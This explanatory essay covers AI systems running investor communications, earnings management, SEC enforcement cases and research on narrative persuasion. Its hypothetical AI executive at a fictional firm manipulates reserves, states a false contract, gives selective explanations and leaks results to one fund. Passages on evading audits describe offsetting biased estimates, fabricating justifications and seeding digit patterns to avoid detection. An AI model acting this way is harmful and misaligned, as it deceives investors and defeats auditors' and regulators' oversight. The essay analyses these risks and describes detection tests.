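# AI executives, investor persuasion and securities law

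## How company statements reach share prices, and what an AI executive is

An AI executive is an AI system that drafts, delivers or decides what a company tells its investors. It might only write the first version of a press release, or it might have authority over the message itself. Most systems that could fill this role are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, write and hold conversations. What companies tell investors moves share prices, and securities law limits how companies may communicate with them, under rules that lawmakers and courts developed with human executives in mind.

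### What a share price rests on

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profit. Its price depends on how much profit investors expect and on the yearly return they want for waiting and taking the risk.

Arden Tools, a fictional maker of power tools with a US stock market listing, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has 100 million shares at $20 each, so the market values the whole company at $2 billion. Suppose investors expect Arden to earn $2 a share every year, with no growth, and to pay all of it out to them. Suppose too that they want a return of 10% a year. Then the share is worth:

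$2.00 ÷ 0.10 = $20

If investors come to expect growth of 1% a year, the share price becomes $2.00 ÷ (0.10 − 0.01), or about $22.22. The company's market value rises by $222 million, although nothing has changed at the factory. If they come to expect a decline of 1% a year, the price drops to about $18.18. Real valuation models also account for debt, tax and reinvested profit, but they are similarly sensitive to expected growth. Most of the price depends on the company's results in future years, which investors estimate partly from what the company tells them.

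### From the company to the market

US listed companies file an audited annual report (Form 10-K) and unaudited reports for the first three quarters (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Companies usually publish the headline figures in a press release, accompanied by an earnings call, which is a conference call or webcast. The call typically opens with a company official reading a statement about the safe harbour, a legal provision that shields certain statements, mainly forecasts, from liability. The chief executive and finance chief then present the results, and analysts ask questions. Executives can script the presentation but have much less control over the questions. In a 2014 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, a US professional body, 97% of member companies held such calls every quarter.

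Most people look first at earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit for a period divided by its number of shares. Arden's true profit for the quarter is $49.4 million, or 49.4 cents a share. Before the results come out, analysts publish EPS forecasts, and their average, called the consensus forecast, is 50 cents for Arden. Investors have been trading on that forecast for weeks, so the share price already reflects it. The new information on results day is the gap between the forecast and the reported figure.

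Arden's gap is 0.6 cents a share, or $600,000 in all. A one-off loss of that size should take 0.6 cents off a $20 share. Even if the same shortfall recurred every quarter for ever, the formula above would give $1.976 ÷ 0.10 = $19.76, a fall of 24 cents. But if investors take the miss as the first sign of a slow decline, the price would fall much further, towards $18.18. Rounding makes this worse. Companies usually report EPS to the whole cent, so 49.4 cents appears as $0.49, which makes the shortfall obvious. Another $100,000 of profit would have raised EPS to 49.5 cents, which would have appeared as $0.50.

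Many companies also publish guidance, a public forecast of their results. Analysts rely on it, which gives a company some influence over the expectations its results will be judged against. In the United States, the share of firms giving quarterly guidance fell from 75% in 2003 to 27% by 2017, after complaints that it kept attention on the short term. In the eurozone, only about 1% of listed companies gave it in the 2010s. A company that expects its results to be far from its guidance or from the consensus may warn the market early.

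Analysts put the new figures into their spreadsheet models and send revised forecasts to clients. Pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds combine that research with their own models and trade in amounts large enough to move the price. Private investors are more likely to see a headline or the press release itself.

In 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned that this would widen information gaps and raise costs, as Almazora reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change, counted over 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). The proposal was still pending in August. If it goes through, investors could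 wait six months between formal reports, and they would probably give more weight to whatever a company chose to tell them in the meantime.

### Figures, words and two legal terms

A company that wants a higher share price can try earnings management, which means using accounting choices or business decisions to move reported profit towards a desired figure. For example, it could raise this quarter's profit by postponing an advertising campaign until next quarter or by lowering its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay.

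It can also change its wording. Tone is how positive or negative the wording of a statement is, apart from its figures. For example, "a solid quarter in a hard market" and "a weak quarter" can describe the same results. A narrative is an explanation of known facts that implies a forecast. If Arden's sales fell because one big customer postponed an order, they should recover, but if builders now prefer a rival's drill, they won't. Both explanations fit the same sales figure, and investors who believe the first will pay more for the share.

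The legal terms "material" and "scienter" come up in nearly every dispute about such statements. A fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would take it into account. Scienter, the state of mind that US fraud law requires, is intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness.

### Drafting, delivering and deciding

A company can give an AI increasing control over its investor communications. The AI may draft text, while people choose what to release and put their names to it. It may deliver the company's message through a synthetic voice or a chatbot, either by reading a script that people have approved or by answering questions live, which is close to deciding what to say. With the most control, the AI decides what the company tells investors, when to tell them, and what to leave out.

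So far, AI does mostly clerical work for boards. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, that AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, reportedly for agenda planning and analysis before meetings. Customers Bancorp, a listed US bank, has also used AI to deliver remarks on an earnings call, in a clone of its chief executive's voice.

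The best example of an AI that makes decisions is Steve, a network of AI agents from the San Francisco start-up Skyfall AI. In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million, put an AI in charge of it and try to double its revenue in six months. The AI was to control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would still sign the acquisition documents, set up banking and file taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). By November Steve was running three small digital businesses. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, Stanciuc reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026).

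Skyfall AI's launch announcement describes the division of labour. Steve has a model of the business, written as a computer program, that relates customers, product use, revenue and costs. It uses the model to simulate possible actions. Its proposals can include a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence. Before Steve acts, a "policy engine" checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against an ordered set of rules, some set by the owner and some learned by the system. The engine then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for instance, let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval for anything larger. After an action runs, Steve compares the result with the forecast and adjusts the model.

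The results are mixed, and all the figures come from Skyfall. The first business multiplied its monthly revenue by about 2.3 in a quarter. Skyfall's announcement says the second had five years of falling revenue, which "has now stabilized", and that new customers are coming in. Stanciuc reported that the same business was still 3% below its level at purchase. Both accounts can be true, but they would give investors rather different expectations. The third business had been under Steve for only a week. Results from two businesses over a little more than two months, with nothing to compare them against, can't show whether Steve caused the growth in the first.

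Steve's published decisions are about refunds, advertising and customer emails. Skyfall bought the businesses outright, and there is no sign that Steve speaks to a stock market on their behalf. But in one of Skyfall's examples, Steve tested different approaches to the emails customers receive over time, compared the results, and rewrote its instructions around the versions that performed best. If a company used the same process for messages to investors and scored them by the share price, the process would settle on whatever wording raised the price, whether or not that wording gave a fair picture, unless one of the rules stopped it.

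Skyfall co-founder Sam Pasupalak believes this technology still lacks some human skills, including the ability to manage relationships inside a business, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026).

### Listed companies

No listed company is publicly known to have gone as far as Skyfall. The cases that made headlines were more limited than the coverage suggested.

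NetDragon Websoft, a Hong Kong-listed Chinese gaming company, made an AI called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022. The parent company has had a human chief executive, Liu Luyuan, since 2007, according to NetDragon's management page. The rum maker Dictador also gave the title of chief executive to an AI, called Mika. PYMNTS reported that both AIs were decision-support tools and that people still made the major decisions.

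Fortune (2024) reported that International Holding Company (IHC) of Abu Dhabi was adding an AI called Aiden Insight to its board. The Abu Dhabi Media Office described the seat as that of a non-voting observer, and IHC (2025) still called the system an observer when it released a second version the following year. IHC is the largest listed firm in the United Arab Emirates and was worth $238 billion at the time of Fortune's report, so the appointment would be a striking precedent if the AI had any power.

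Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI a vote on its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI, a neural network that analyses the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents, as an independent director with voting rights. The fund's chief executive says that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, and the country's financial regulator says that the appointment breaches national law, as Birchall reports. The Kazakh state owns the whole fund, so SKAI has no outside shareholders to address, but a railway company owned by the fund may soon have some. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of the company's draft Hong Kong listing document, names SKAI as a member of the fund's board "on a pilot basis", alongside the prime minister, the head of the management board and four independent directors. The fund would keep control of the railway company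 after the listing. An AI would then hold one of seven seats on the board of a public company's controlling shareholder, but it would not run the public company or speak for it.

There may be unannounced cases. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that some boards had given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this was "very uncommon". In a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with people. The legal obstacle is that, in McEnteggart's words, "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law."

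### Four things Arden's AI executive might do

Arden Tools has given an AI executive a larger role than any known listed company has. The system does all three jobs: it decides what Arden tells investors, drafts the text, and delivers it on the earnings call and in written answers to individual investors. It also sets some of the estimates in the accounts. People still sign the filings. Shortly before the quarterly results, the board gives the system one instruction, to support the share price, without saying how. The true profit is 49.4 cents a share and the consensus forecast is 50.

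One option is a *managed number*. Each quarter Arden sets aside an estimated amount for warranty repairs. The AI has no new evidence about repairs, but it cuts the estimate by enough to add $100,000 to after-tax profit. Profit is now $49.5 million, or 49.5 cents a share, which rounds to $0.50 in the press release and meets the forecast.

The AI could instead report $0.49 without changing the profit, and tell investors a *false fact*. On the earnings call, it tells analysts that Arden has signed a three-year contract to supply a national chain of hardware stores. The two companies have held talks, but there is no contract.

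A *one-sided explanation* need not contain any false statements. Arden sold 3% fewer tools than a year earlier at prices 5% higher, so revenue rose by about 2%, and the press release gives all of these figures. On the call, the AI says that builders are willing to pay more for better tools, which implies wider profit margins in the years ahead. It does not mention that the figures also fit another explanation, in which the higher prices are driving customers away and sales have further to fall.

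The last course is *private tailoring*. Investors write to the AI between earnings calls, and it answers each of them separately. A pension fund that asks whether Arden's dividend is safe gets a description of the company that emphasizes steady cash flow. A fund that looks for fast-growing companies gets one that emphasizes a new range of cordless drills. Neither fund sees the other's answer, and every fact in both answers is already in Arden's public filings. In a variant, the AI also tells one of the funds the 49.4 cents figure a week before the press release makes it public.

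## Meeting the forecast by a cent: the SEC's earnings-per-share cases

Raising Arden's reported earnings per share from $0.49 to $0.50 takes only $100,000 of extra profit, 0.2% of the quarter's total. That is an after-tax figure, so the AI has to cut the warranty estimate by about $127,000 at the US federal rate of 21%. If missing the forecast would have lowered the share price by just 1%, the cut has protected $20 million of market value.

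If tools break as often as Arden first expected, repairs will cost more than the company set aside, and the shortfall will lower a later quarter's earnings per share by a tenth of a cent.

Finance staff at several US companies have made adjustments of about this size by hand, and the SEC has fined the companies for it.

### Three ways to reach a forecast

An accrual, such as Arden's warranty reserve, is an accounting entry that puts a cost or a sale in the period it belongs to, even if the cash moves at another time. Accrual management means choosing the estimates behind these entries with a profit target in mind. Accounting rules allow judgement because nobody knows how many drills will break, but a company should change an estimate only when it learns something new about the drills.

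Real earnings management changes a company's operations rather than its accounting. Arden could cancel a month of advertising, or offer shops a discount to buy drills now instead of next quarter. Profit rises, and the accounts report it correctly. The company may still be worse off, because it has given up margin or lost future customers.

The third method is to lower the forecast rather than change the reported profit. If cautious guidance led analysts to cut their consensus from 50 cents to 49, Arden's true result would meet it. Researchers call the gradual lowering of forecasts before results the "walk-down". Companies can cause it with public guidance or with private calls to analysts, which raise separate legal problems.

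### The cases

In September 2020 the SEC announced the first two cases from its EPS Initiative, a programme that searches company data for signs of earnings management. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, as most companies do in these cases.

In October 2015, the first draft of third-quarter accounts at Interface, a carpet tile maker, came out two cents short of analysts' consensus forecast of $0.31 a share. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020), the corporate controller told staff to find "a pick up of about 740k". That day, they cut the recorded cost of a stock grant by $628,000. They also added only $100,000 to the reserve for management bonuses, when the company's own forecasts called for about $1.67 million. The new figures still fell just short, so the controller and the finance chief cancelled the whole $225,000 set aside for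 a consultant's bonus, which the company still owed. That added $0.002 a share, enough to round earnings up to $0.31.

The last step looks a lot like Arden's warranty cut, but it came on top of much larger ones. The SEC put true earnings per share four cents below the consensus and the overstatement of pre-tax profit at $3.12 million, or 12%. Over five quarters the overstatement ranged from 5% to 15%. Interface also had trouble putting the money back, and at the end of 2015 it had set aside only $75,000 of the $300,000 it owed the consultant.

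Fulton Financial, a Pennsylvania bank group, did the reverse and saved profit for later. It owned rights to collect fees for servicing mortgages, and had recorded a $3 million allowance against a fall in their value. When interest rates rose in late 2016, the rights recovered, and Fulton released $1.7 million of the allowance into profit. After Fulton had calculated its preliminary EPS, a new report from its outside valuer supported releasing the rest. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Fulton Financial Corporation* (2020), a Fulton manager asked whether the valuer could revisit its assumptions "to lower the value", and the valuer replied that this was "not a problem". Fulton kept the remaining $1.3 million allowance through the next quarter, when it was on course to beat the consensus by three cents without releasing it. It released the allowance in mid-2017, which added the cent of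 EPS it needed to avoid missing the consensus that quarter.

The sums in these cases can be small. In October 2015 the chief accounting officer of Gentex, which makes dimming glass and electronics for cars, set aside $300,000 for a planned executive bonus. He saw that this would make the company miss analysts' consensus estimate of $0.27 per share, and took back $200,000 the next day. He told the finance chief by email that he "had to reduce in order to keep .27 per share", according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Gentex Corporation and Kevin C. Nash* (2023). The finance chief answered "good call". The board had not yet approved the bonus plan, so it isn't obvious that the original $300,000 was right either, and the SEC never named a correct amount. The SEC objected that nobody had done the required analysis before either entry. Gentex paid $4 million and the accounting officer $75,000.

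Interface paid a $5 million penalty and Fulton paid $1.5 million, according to the SEC (2020). Healthcare Services Group paid $6 million in the initiative's third case, according to the SEC (2021). It was late in recording the cost of settling employees' lawsuits, as Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Continues to Scrutinize Earnings Management Through Its EPS Initiative* explains. The pest control company Rollins paid $8 million, and its former finance chief paid $100,000, for cutting reserves in two quarters by enough to round EPS up to the next cent. The SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022) described the $8 million as the initiative's highest penalty on a company up to then.

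Real earnings management has also reached the courts. Nicodemus (2022) reported that an implant maker, Surgalign, would pay $2 million in a case the SEC credited to the EPS Initiative, and would recover nearly $600,000 in pay from four executives. The company, then called RTI Surgical, had shipped customers' orders early to reach quarterly revenue targets. In August 2026 a federal court ruled for the SEC on most of its claims against the former chief executive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). The orders were genuine, so the case depended on what the company had failed to disclose. The court found that he knew about the early shipments and the risk they posed to future revenue, and that RTI had not adequately told investors about either.

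### How the SEC finds them

The SEC has described its method only as "risk-based data analytics". Interface gave a better clue when it told shareholders that the agency had been examining its EPS calculations and "rounding practices" since November 2017.

Companies publish their profit and share count, so anyone can calculate EPS to a fraction of a cent and look for signs that managers have influenced the rounding. If they haven't, the first digit after the whole cents should be a 4 about one time in ten. Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2023), in *Quadrophobia*, found that 4 appears less often than that in US companies' results, because managers with a figure like Arden's 49.4 have a reason to find another tenth of a cent. Companies with a history of unusually few 4s were also more likely to correct their accounts later or to face SEC action.

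One result of 49.5 proves nothing. Even ten years of quarterly results without a 4 would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 40 times), so among 4,000 innocent companies, around 60 would show that pattern. The SEC can use the pattern to decide which companies to ask for emails and journal entries, and at Gentex the emails were damning.

### Which rules a managed number breaks

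In Arden's case, the easiest charges to prove would be accounting and reporting violations. US law requires listed companies to keep accurate books, have adequate accounting controls, and file accurate reports, and the SEC doesn't have to show scienter for any of these charges. It charged Interface, Fulton, Rollins and Gentex under all three requirements.

Interface and Rollins also faced charges under parts of the Securities Act that prohibit obtaining money through untrue statements and doing business in a way that deceives buyers of shares. These charges require only negligence. None of the four companies faced a charge under Rule 10b-5, the main US fraud rule, which requires scienter. But the accounting officer at Gentex and the former finance chief at Rollins were charged under a ban on knowingly evading accounting controls or knowingly falsifying records.

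Arden could hardly avoid liability by pointing out that an AI made the entry, because the duty to keep accurate books belongs to the company, whatever the AI knew or intended. The ban on knowingly falsifying records fits less well, unless a person at Arden understood what the system was doing.

Arden's $100,000 adjustment could be material despite its small size. Accountants often treat an error below 5% of profit as immaterial, but SEC staff said in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999) that this can't be the only test. A small error can be material if it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, which is the whole purpose of Arden's adjustment.

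The current SEC seems less eager to bring such cases. It started 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. It has concentrated on deliberate deception. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) accused the former finance chief of Archer-Daniels-Midland, a farm commodities company, of shifting profit into its nutrition business so that the business appeared to meet its growth targets. He allegedly used rebates and price changes that outside customers didn't normally get. The company settled fraud charges for $40 million, as Mondaq's *SEC Brings Accounting and Disclosure Fraud Charges Against Public Company* reported.

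The SEC then brought an action against Key Tronic, a contract manufacturer, in April 2026. Shah and Wu (2026), in *Key Tronic Case Shows SEC Isn't Ignoring Controls Violations*, called it the first non-fraud action against a public company under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. Staff at a Minnesota factory had recorded parts as being in production when they weren't, which moved manufacturing costs out of the period's expenses and raised profit. Some entries grouped expensive parts that could not have made any real product. Staff called these "Monster Jobs", according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Key Tronic Corporation* (2026).

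Key Tronic received an internal complaint on the morning of its results. Within hours it confirmed the complaint and removed $981,000 of false pre-tax profit. It also corrected several other errors, which added back about $764,000, some of it from earlier quarters. The company then reported growth of six cents a share. Without the items from earlier quarters, growth would have been zero. Management had compared the corrections with a threshold based on revenue and decided they were too small to matter. The SEC considered this analysis inadequate.

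The company paid no penalty, and two executives paid $35,000 between them. Bandy, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *SEC’s Recent Public Company Settlement Provides Guidance for Corporate Resolutions*, think the SEC probably found that the company hadn't benefited, for example by selling shares at an inflated price. If so, Arden might be treated leniently if it issued no shares while the price was too high and corrected its accounts quickly. It would be unwise to count on this, because the SEC set up a special unit for accounting cases in August 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *SEC Formalizes Focus on Accounting Fraud*, 2026).

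### How common it is

Enforcement cases can't show how often companies manage earnings, because the SEC finds only some of the illegal cases and much of the practice is legal. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 executives and interviewed 20 more. About 78% said they would give up some long-term value to keep earnings smooth. To reach a target, 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Only about 28% would draw on reserves, and about 8% would change accounting assumptions. These last two figures may be too low, because the survey came soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when few people wanted to admit to accounting tricks.

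In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) examined US companies' annual results from 1976 to 1994. They divided each profit or loss by the company's market value and sorted the results into narrow bands. They expected the number of companies to change smoothly from one band to the next, but found too few small losses and too many small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss had turned it into a profit.

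Durtschi and Easton (2005) objected that the method could create the gap by itself. Investors value companies with small losses differently from companies with small profits, so dividing earnings by market value can separate the two groups. But Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) found that the gap disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives certify their accounts and raised the penalties for false ones. A change in the law shouldn't remove a gap produced only by arithmetic. Some companies may have switched to other ways of managing earnings, since Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that accrual management fell after the Act while real earnings management rose.

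Matsumoto (2002) estimated what analysts should have forecast from each company's past earnings and share returns, then compared that with their actual forecasts. Companies with more short-term institutional shareholders were more likely to have unusually low forecasts, and to meet or beat them. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) found that analysts tended to start with forecasts that were too high, then lower them to a level the company could beat. This pattern was strongest where the company or its executives sold shares after the results, which suggests that managers influenced the forecasts.

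These habits have lasted, at least in part. The 169 finance chiefs surveyed by Dichev, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2013) typically estimated that a fifth of companies misrepresent their performance in any given period, by about 10% of EPS. In 2025 the data firm FactSet reported that, on average over five years, about 78% of S&P 500 companies beat the consensus forecast. Companies would not beat unbiased forecasts that often, but analysts have their own reasons to forecast low, and the figure alone can't show who lowered the forecasts.

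### Why it continues when investors expect it

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, the economist Jeremy Stein (1989) showed why managers would still stretch earnings even if investors expected it and subtracted the usual amount. In his model, investors can't see a company's underlying profit, which is partly lasting and partly luck. They see only reported profit, which the manager can raise by borrowing from future profit at a loss.

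A simplified version with Arden's numbers shows how it works. Suppose investors treat a tenth of any profit surprise as permanent. An extra $1 million every quarter is $4 million a year, worth $40 million at a 10% return, so a $1 million surprise adds about $4 million to Arden's market value. Say the manager pulls forward *b* million dollars of profit, which destroys *b*² ÷ 2 million of long-term value, because each further dollar takes a more damaging discount or delay. The manager puts a weight of 0.2 on today's market value and 0.8 on the long term. If investors expect an amount *e*, they subtract it, and the manager's payoff is:

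0.2 × 4 × (*b* − *e*) − 0.8 × *b*² ÷ 2

If investors expect honesty, *e* is zero and an honest manager scores zero. Pulling forward $1 million scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the manager does it. Investors then catch on and subtract $1 million from reported profit every quarter. The manager now gains nothing in the market and scores −0.4. Stopping would lower the score further, to −0.8, because reported profit would come in $1 million below what investors expected and they would take this for real weakness.

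The best choice of *b* is 1 whatever investors expect, because *e* changes the total score but not the gain from pulling forward one more dollar. Investors still arrive at the right price, so Arden loses $500,000 of value every quarter for nothing. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal heard similar reasoning in their interviews. If investors believe any healthy company can find a spare cent, they will conclude that a company that misses by a cent must be in real trouble.

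An AI executive would change two of these numbers. Arden's board told its system only to support the share price. If that raised the weight on today's price from 0.2 to 0.5, the best *b* would rise from $1 million to $4 million, and the loss from $500,000 to $8 million a quarter. The AI might also find less harmful ways to move profit. If these halved the damage from any given amount, with the weight still at 0.2, the system would pull forward twice as much and the total loss would double to $1 million. Less harmful methods therefore don't necessarily reduce the total loss, though the doubling depends on the shape of the cost curve.

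The investors in Stein's model also know the manager's priorities. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) showed that when investors are unsure of those priorities, they can't subtract the right amount from reported profit, so they learn less from it. Few outsiders would know what instruction Arden's board had given.

### What an AI could search

A finance team closing the books has only a few days and a handful of ideas to work with. Suppose Arden's accounts contain ten estimates, and the evidence supports a low, a middle and a high value for each. That makes 59,049 possible sets of accounts, or about 1.2 million combinations if there are also 20 possible wordings for next quarter's guidance. Software could score all of them for their likely effect on the share price over several quarters. Reporting $0.49 now, with guidance that lowers the next forecast, might score better than straining to reach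 $0.50. Fulton's staff did a crude version of this search when they changed an accounting policy, asked for a lower valuation and held back the allowance. Researchers have already tested what language models choose when given the role of finance chief.

The warranty cut would not be among those 59,049 sets, because Arden has no evidence for it. The harder case is a set in which every estimate is defensible and the AI chose each one to reach the target. The US auditing standard AS 2810 requires auditors to consider whether individually reasonable estimates show bias when taken together. This check works best when the estimates are all biased in the same direction. A system that needs only $100,000 could make some estimates cautious and others generous, and still reach 49.5 cents.

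Some of the other warning signs would also weaken. Much of the SEC's case against Interface and Gentex rested on missing paperwork, and a language model can write a fluent justification for any estimate in seconds. A system that had information about the missing 4s could leave a few in quarters when they did no harm. There would also be fewer witnesses. At Key Tronic, a divisional controller told her boss that she was "very uncomfortable" with the false entries, and a complaint from inside the company exposed them. Auditors also have less power over quarterly results than people may assume. Key Tronic's auditor advised postponing the announcement, but the company went ahead that same day.

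Drills will still break whatever the wording, though, and auditors can compare each year's warranty estimates with the repairs that followed. Estimates that repeatedly fall short just when Arden needs an extra cent per share will stand out after a few years. The AI's own records could expose the pattern sooner. According to McGuireWoods, Ryan Wolfe, chief accountant of the SEC's enforcement division, has singled out cases with a basic mismatch between how management sees its results and what it tells investors. If Arden kept a log showing that the system tested reserves against a 50-cent target, the log would be strong evidence of such a mismatch.

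Auditors could also run a test that is impossible with a human finance chief. They could give the system the same repair records twice, once with a consensus forecast of 50 cents and once with 48. If the warranty estimate changes, the forecast is influencing the accounts. Arden could prevent this by withholding the forecast from the part of the system that sets the estimates, but the part that runs the earnings call would still need it.

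## Explaining the same facts differently: the narrative persuasion experiment

Suppose Arden's AI leaves the warranty reserve unchanged and reports $0.49 a share. On the earnings call, it can still say that builders are paying more for better tools, and omit the possibility that higher prices caused the 3% fall in unit sales. Everyone on the call already has the sales figures, so the AI is only offering an interpretation of them. Shareholders of the online lender Upstart have raised in court the separate question of whether such an omission is unlawful.

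In standard economic models of persuasion, a speaker persuades by knowing something the listener doesn't, and listeners who already have all the facts ignore a biased speaker. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) described how the speaker might still mislead those listeners by explaining the same facts differently. Two other economists later tested the idea on pairs of people playing for small cash bonuses.

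### The explanation that fits best

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, listeners compare the explanations they have heard and adopt the one under which the known data were most likely. They prefer explanation A to explanation B if:

Pr(data | A) ≥ Pr(data | B)

Take a company with ten years of results, where S is a success (a profitable year) and F is a failure:

F F S F F S F S S S

There are five of each, so the simplest explanation is that the company has a 50% chance of success every year. The probability of this exact sequence is then:

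0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

Now suppose someone says that everything changed after year seven, when a new chief executive took over. Two of the first seven years were successes, which suggests an old success rate of 2/7. All three years since then were successes, which suggests a new rate of 100%. Under this explanation, the probability of the sequence is:

(2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ × 1³ ≈ 0.0152

That is about 15 times higher, so a listener who follows the rule adopts the second explanation. The forecast for year eleven rises from 50% to 100%.

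Schwartzstein and Sunderam's own calculations are a little more cautious. Their listeners start by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and average over all of them, instead of accepting exact rates from the speaker. In one example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. If the chance of success never changed, the probability of that record is 1.7%, and the sixth startup has a 57% chance of succeeding. If only the last three startups are relevant, the probability of the record is 8.3%, and the sixth has an 80% chance. Listeners therefore adopt the second explanation, even though the first is true in the example. For the ten-year record, the same method reduces the advantage of the break after year seven from 15 times to about four, and the new forecast from 100% to 80%.

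The rule limits what speakers can get listeners to believe. One successful free throw won't convince anyone that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws too. An explanation that fits the data well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising data give listeners little reason to change their minds. Speakers have the most freedom when results are mostly due to chance, as they often are in financial markets, because the true explanation then fits poorly and other explanations can easily fit better.

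### Choosing the break after seeing the results

The break after year seven isn't impressive, because nobody predicted it. The speaker saw the results first and put the break just before a run of three successes.

If the company's results really are coin flips, ten flips can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. The speaker can place one break anywhere from the end of year two to the end of year eight, then pick the success rates before and after it that fit best. In 338 of the 1,024 cases, this produces an explanation that beats the constant 50% by at least as much as this one does. So even if nothing ever changed at the company, a speaker could find an explanation this good about a third of the time.

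Listeners can correct for the speaker's freedom to pick the best-fitting break date and success rates by averaging over all seven possible dates and all possible rates. The probability of the ten results then falls from 0.0152 to 0.00074, below the 0.00098 for a constant 50%. Comparing it with exactly 50% may be unfair, since the listener may not have had that number in mind beforehand. Averaging over all constant rates instead gives 0.00036, so the results favor a break by about two to one. A listener who started with even odds between a break and no break would forecast a success rate of 59% using the constant 50% and 64% using the average, both well below 100%.

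Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners make no such correction. This assumption is quite plausible, since even experimental economists only recently began publicly registering their hypotheses before collecting data.

### Advisers, investors and three numbers

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, turned the theory into an online game. Each round paired an "adviser" with an "investor", and both saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, between the end of year two and the end of year eight, and that each chief executive had a fixed chance of success, drawn at random by a computer. The investor had to estimate the current chief executive's chance of success. For the ten-year record above, the ideal estimate would be about 71%, which is higher than before because both players know that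 the chief executive changed.

Before the investor answered, the adviser sent a message with three numbers: the date of the change, the old success rate and the current one. The adviser could choose any combination, true or false. Only the investor's estimate of the current rate affected anyone's pay, so the other two numbers served only as an explanation.

Each player could win a £3.75 bonus. Investors were most likely to win it if their estimate was accurate, and a third of the advisers had the same incentive. Another third were more likely to win the higher the investor's estimate was, and the rest were more likely to win the lower it was. For an adviser who wanted a high estimate, the chance of winning was 1 − (1 − estimate)². If the investor answered 70%, this adviser had a 91% chance of the bonus, while one who wanted a low estimate had a 51% chance. Investors knew that the three types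 were equally common, but not which type was advising them.

In the first version, from March 2022, advisers knew the true date and both true rates. In the second, from June 2023, they knew only what the investors knew, and the investors were aware of this. Each version had 180 advisers and 180 investors, who played ten rounds and got no feedback until the end.

When advisers had extra information, investors whose adviser wanted a high estimate answered 5.1 percentage points higher than those whose adviser wanted an accurate one. Those whose adviser wanted a low estimate answered 6.4 points lower. When advisers had no extra information, the shifts were 4.0 points up and 5.6 points down. Standard theory predicts no shift in this second version, which is closer to Arden's earnings call.

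The shifts also made investors less accurate. In a preregistered test by Barron and Fries, investors with informed advisers missed the true rate by an average of 10.2 points when the adviser wanted them to be accurate, and by 15.3 points when the adviser did not.

Advisers seemed to understand that their explanation had to fit the record. Compared with advisers who wanted accuracy, informed advisers who wanted a high estimate overstated the current success rate by about 12 points and understated the old rate by 3 points. Blaming the previous chief executive for more of the failures makes an optimistic claim about the new one easier to reconcile with the record.

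A shift of four or five points could be worth a lot to Arden. Suppose investors think the company is equally likely to grow or shrink by 1% a year. The share is worth the average of $22.22 and $18.18, or $20.20. If the AI's explanation raises the chance of growth to 55%, each share gains 20 cents and the company gains $20 million. Professional investors might be swayed less than people playing for £3.75, since they have other sources and more reason to check. But a good speech might persuade more than a message of three numbers, because it also has emotional appeal.

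### How much the explanation itself adds

After the ten rounds of the second version, the same people played five more with a simple computer program as a rival adviser. Investors had to choose between a message from the human and one from the program, without knowing which was which. The program always gave the true current success rate. In one of the five rounds, it also gave the true date and the true old rate, so the investor was choosing between the human's message and the whole truth. Investors picked the human's message 49% of the time, which means they couldn't recognise the truth. The figure doesn't measure how often deception succeeded, because a third of the human advisers were trying to be accurate.

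In the other four rounds, the program gave either the best-fitting explanation for its forecast or a random one. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message when the program gave the best-fitting explanation than when it gave a random one. The forecast was the same in both cases, so the explanation must have caused the difference.

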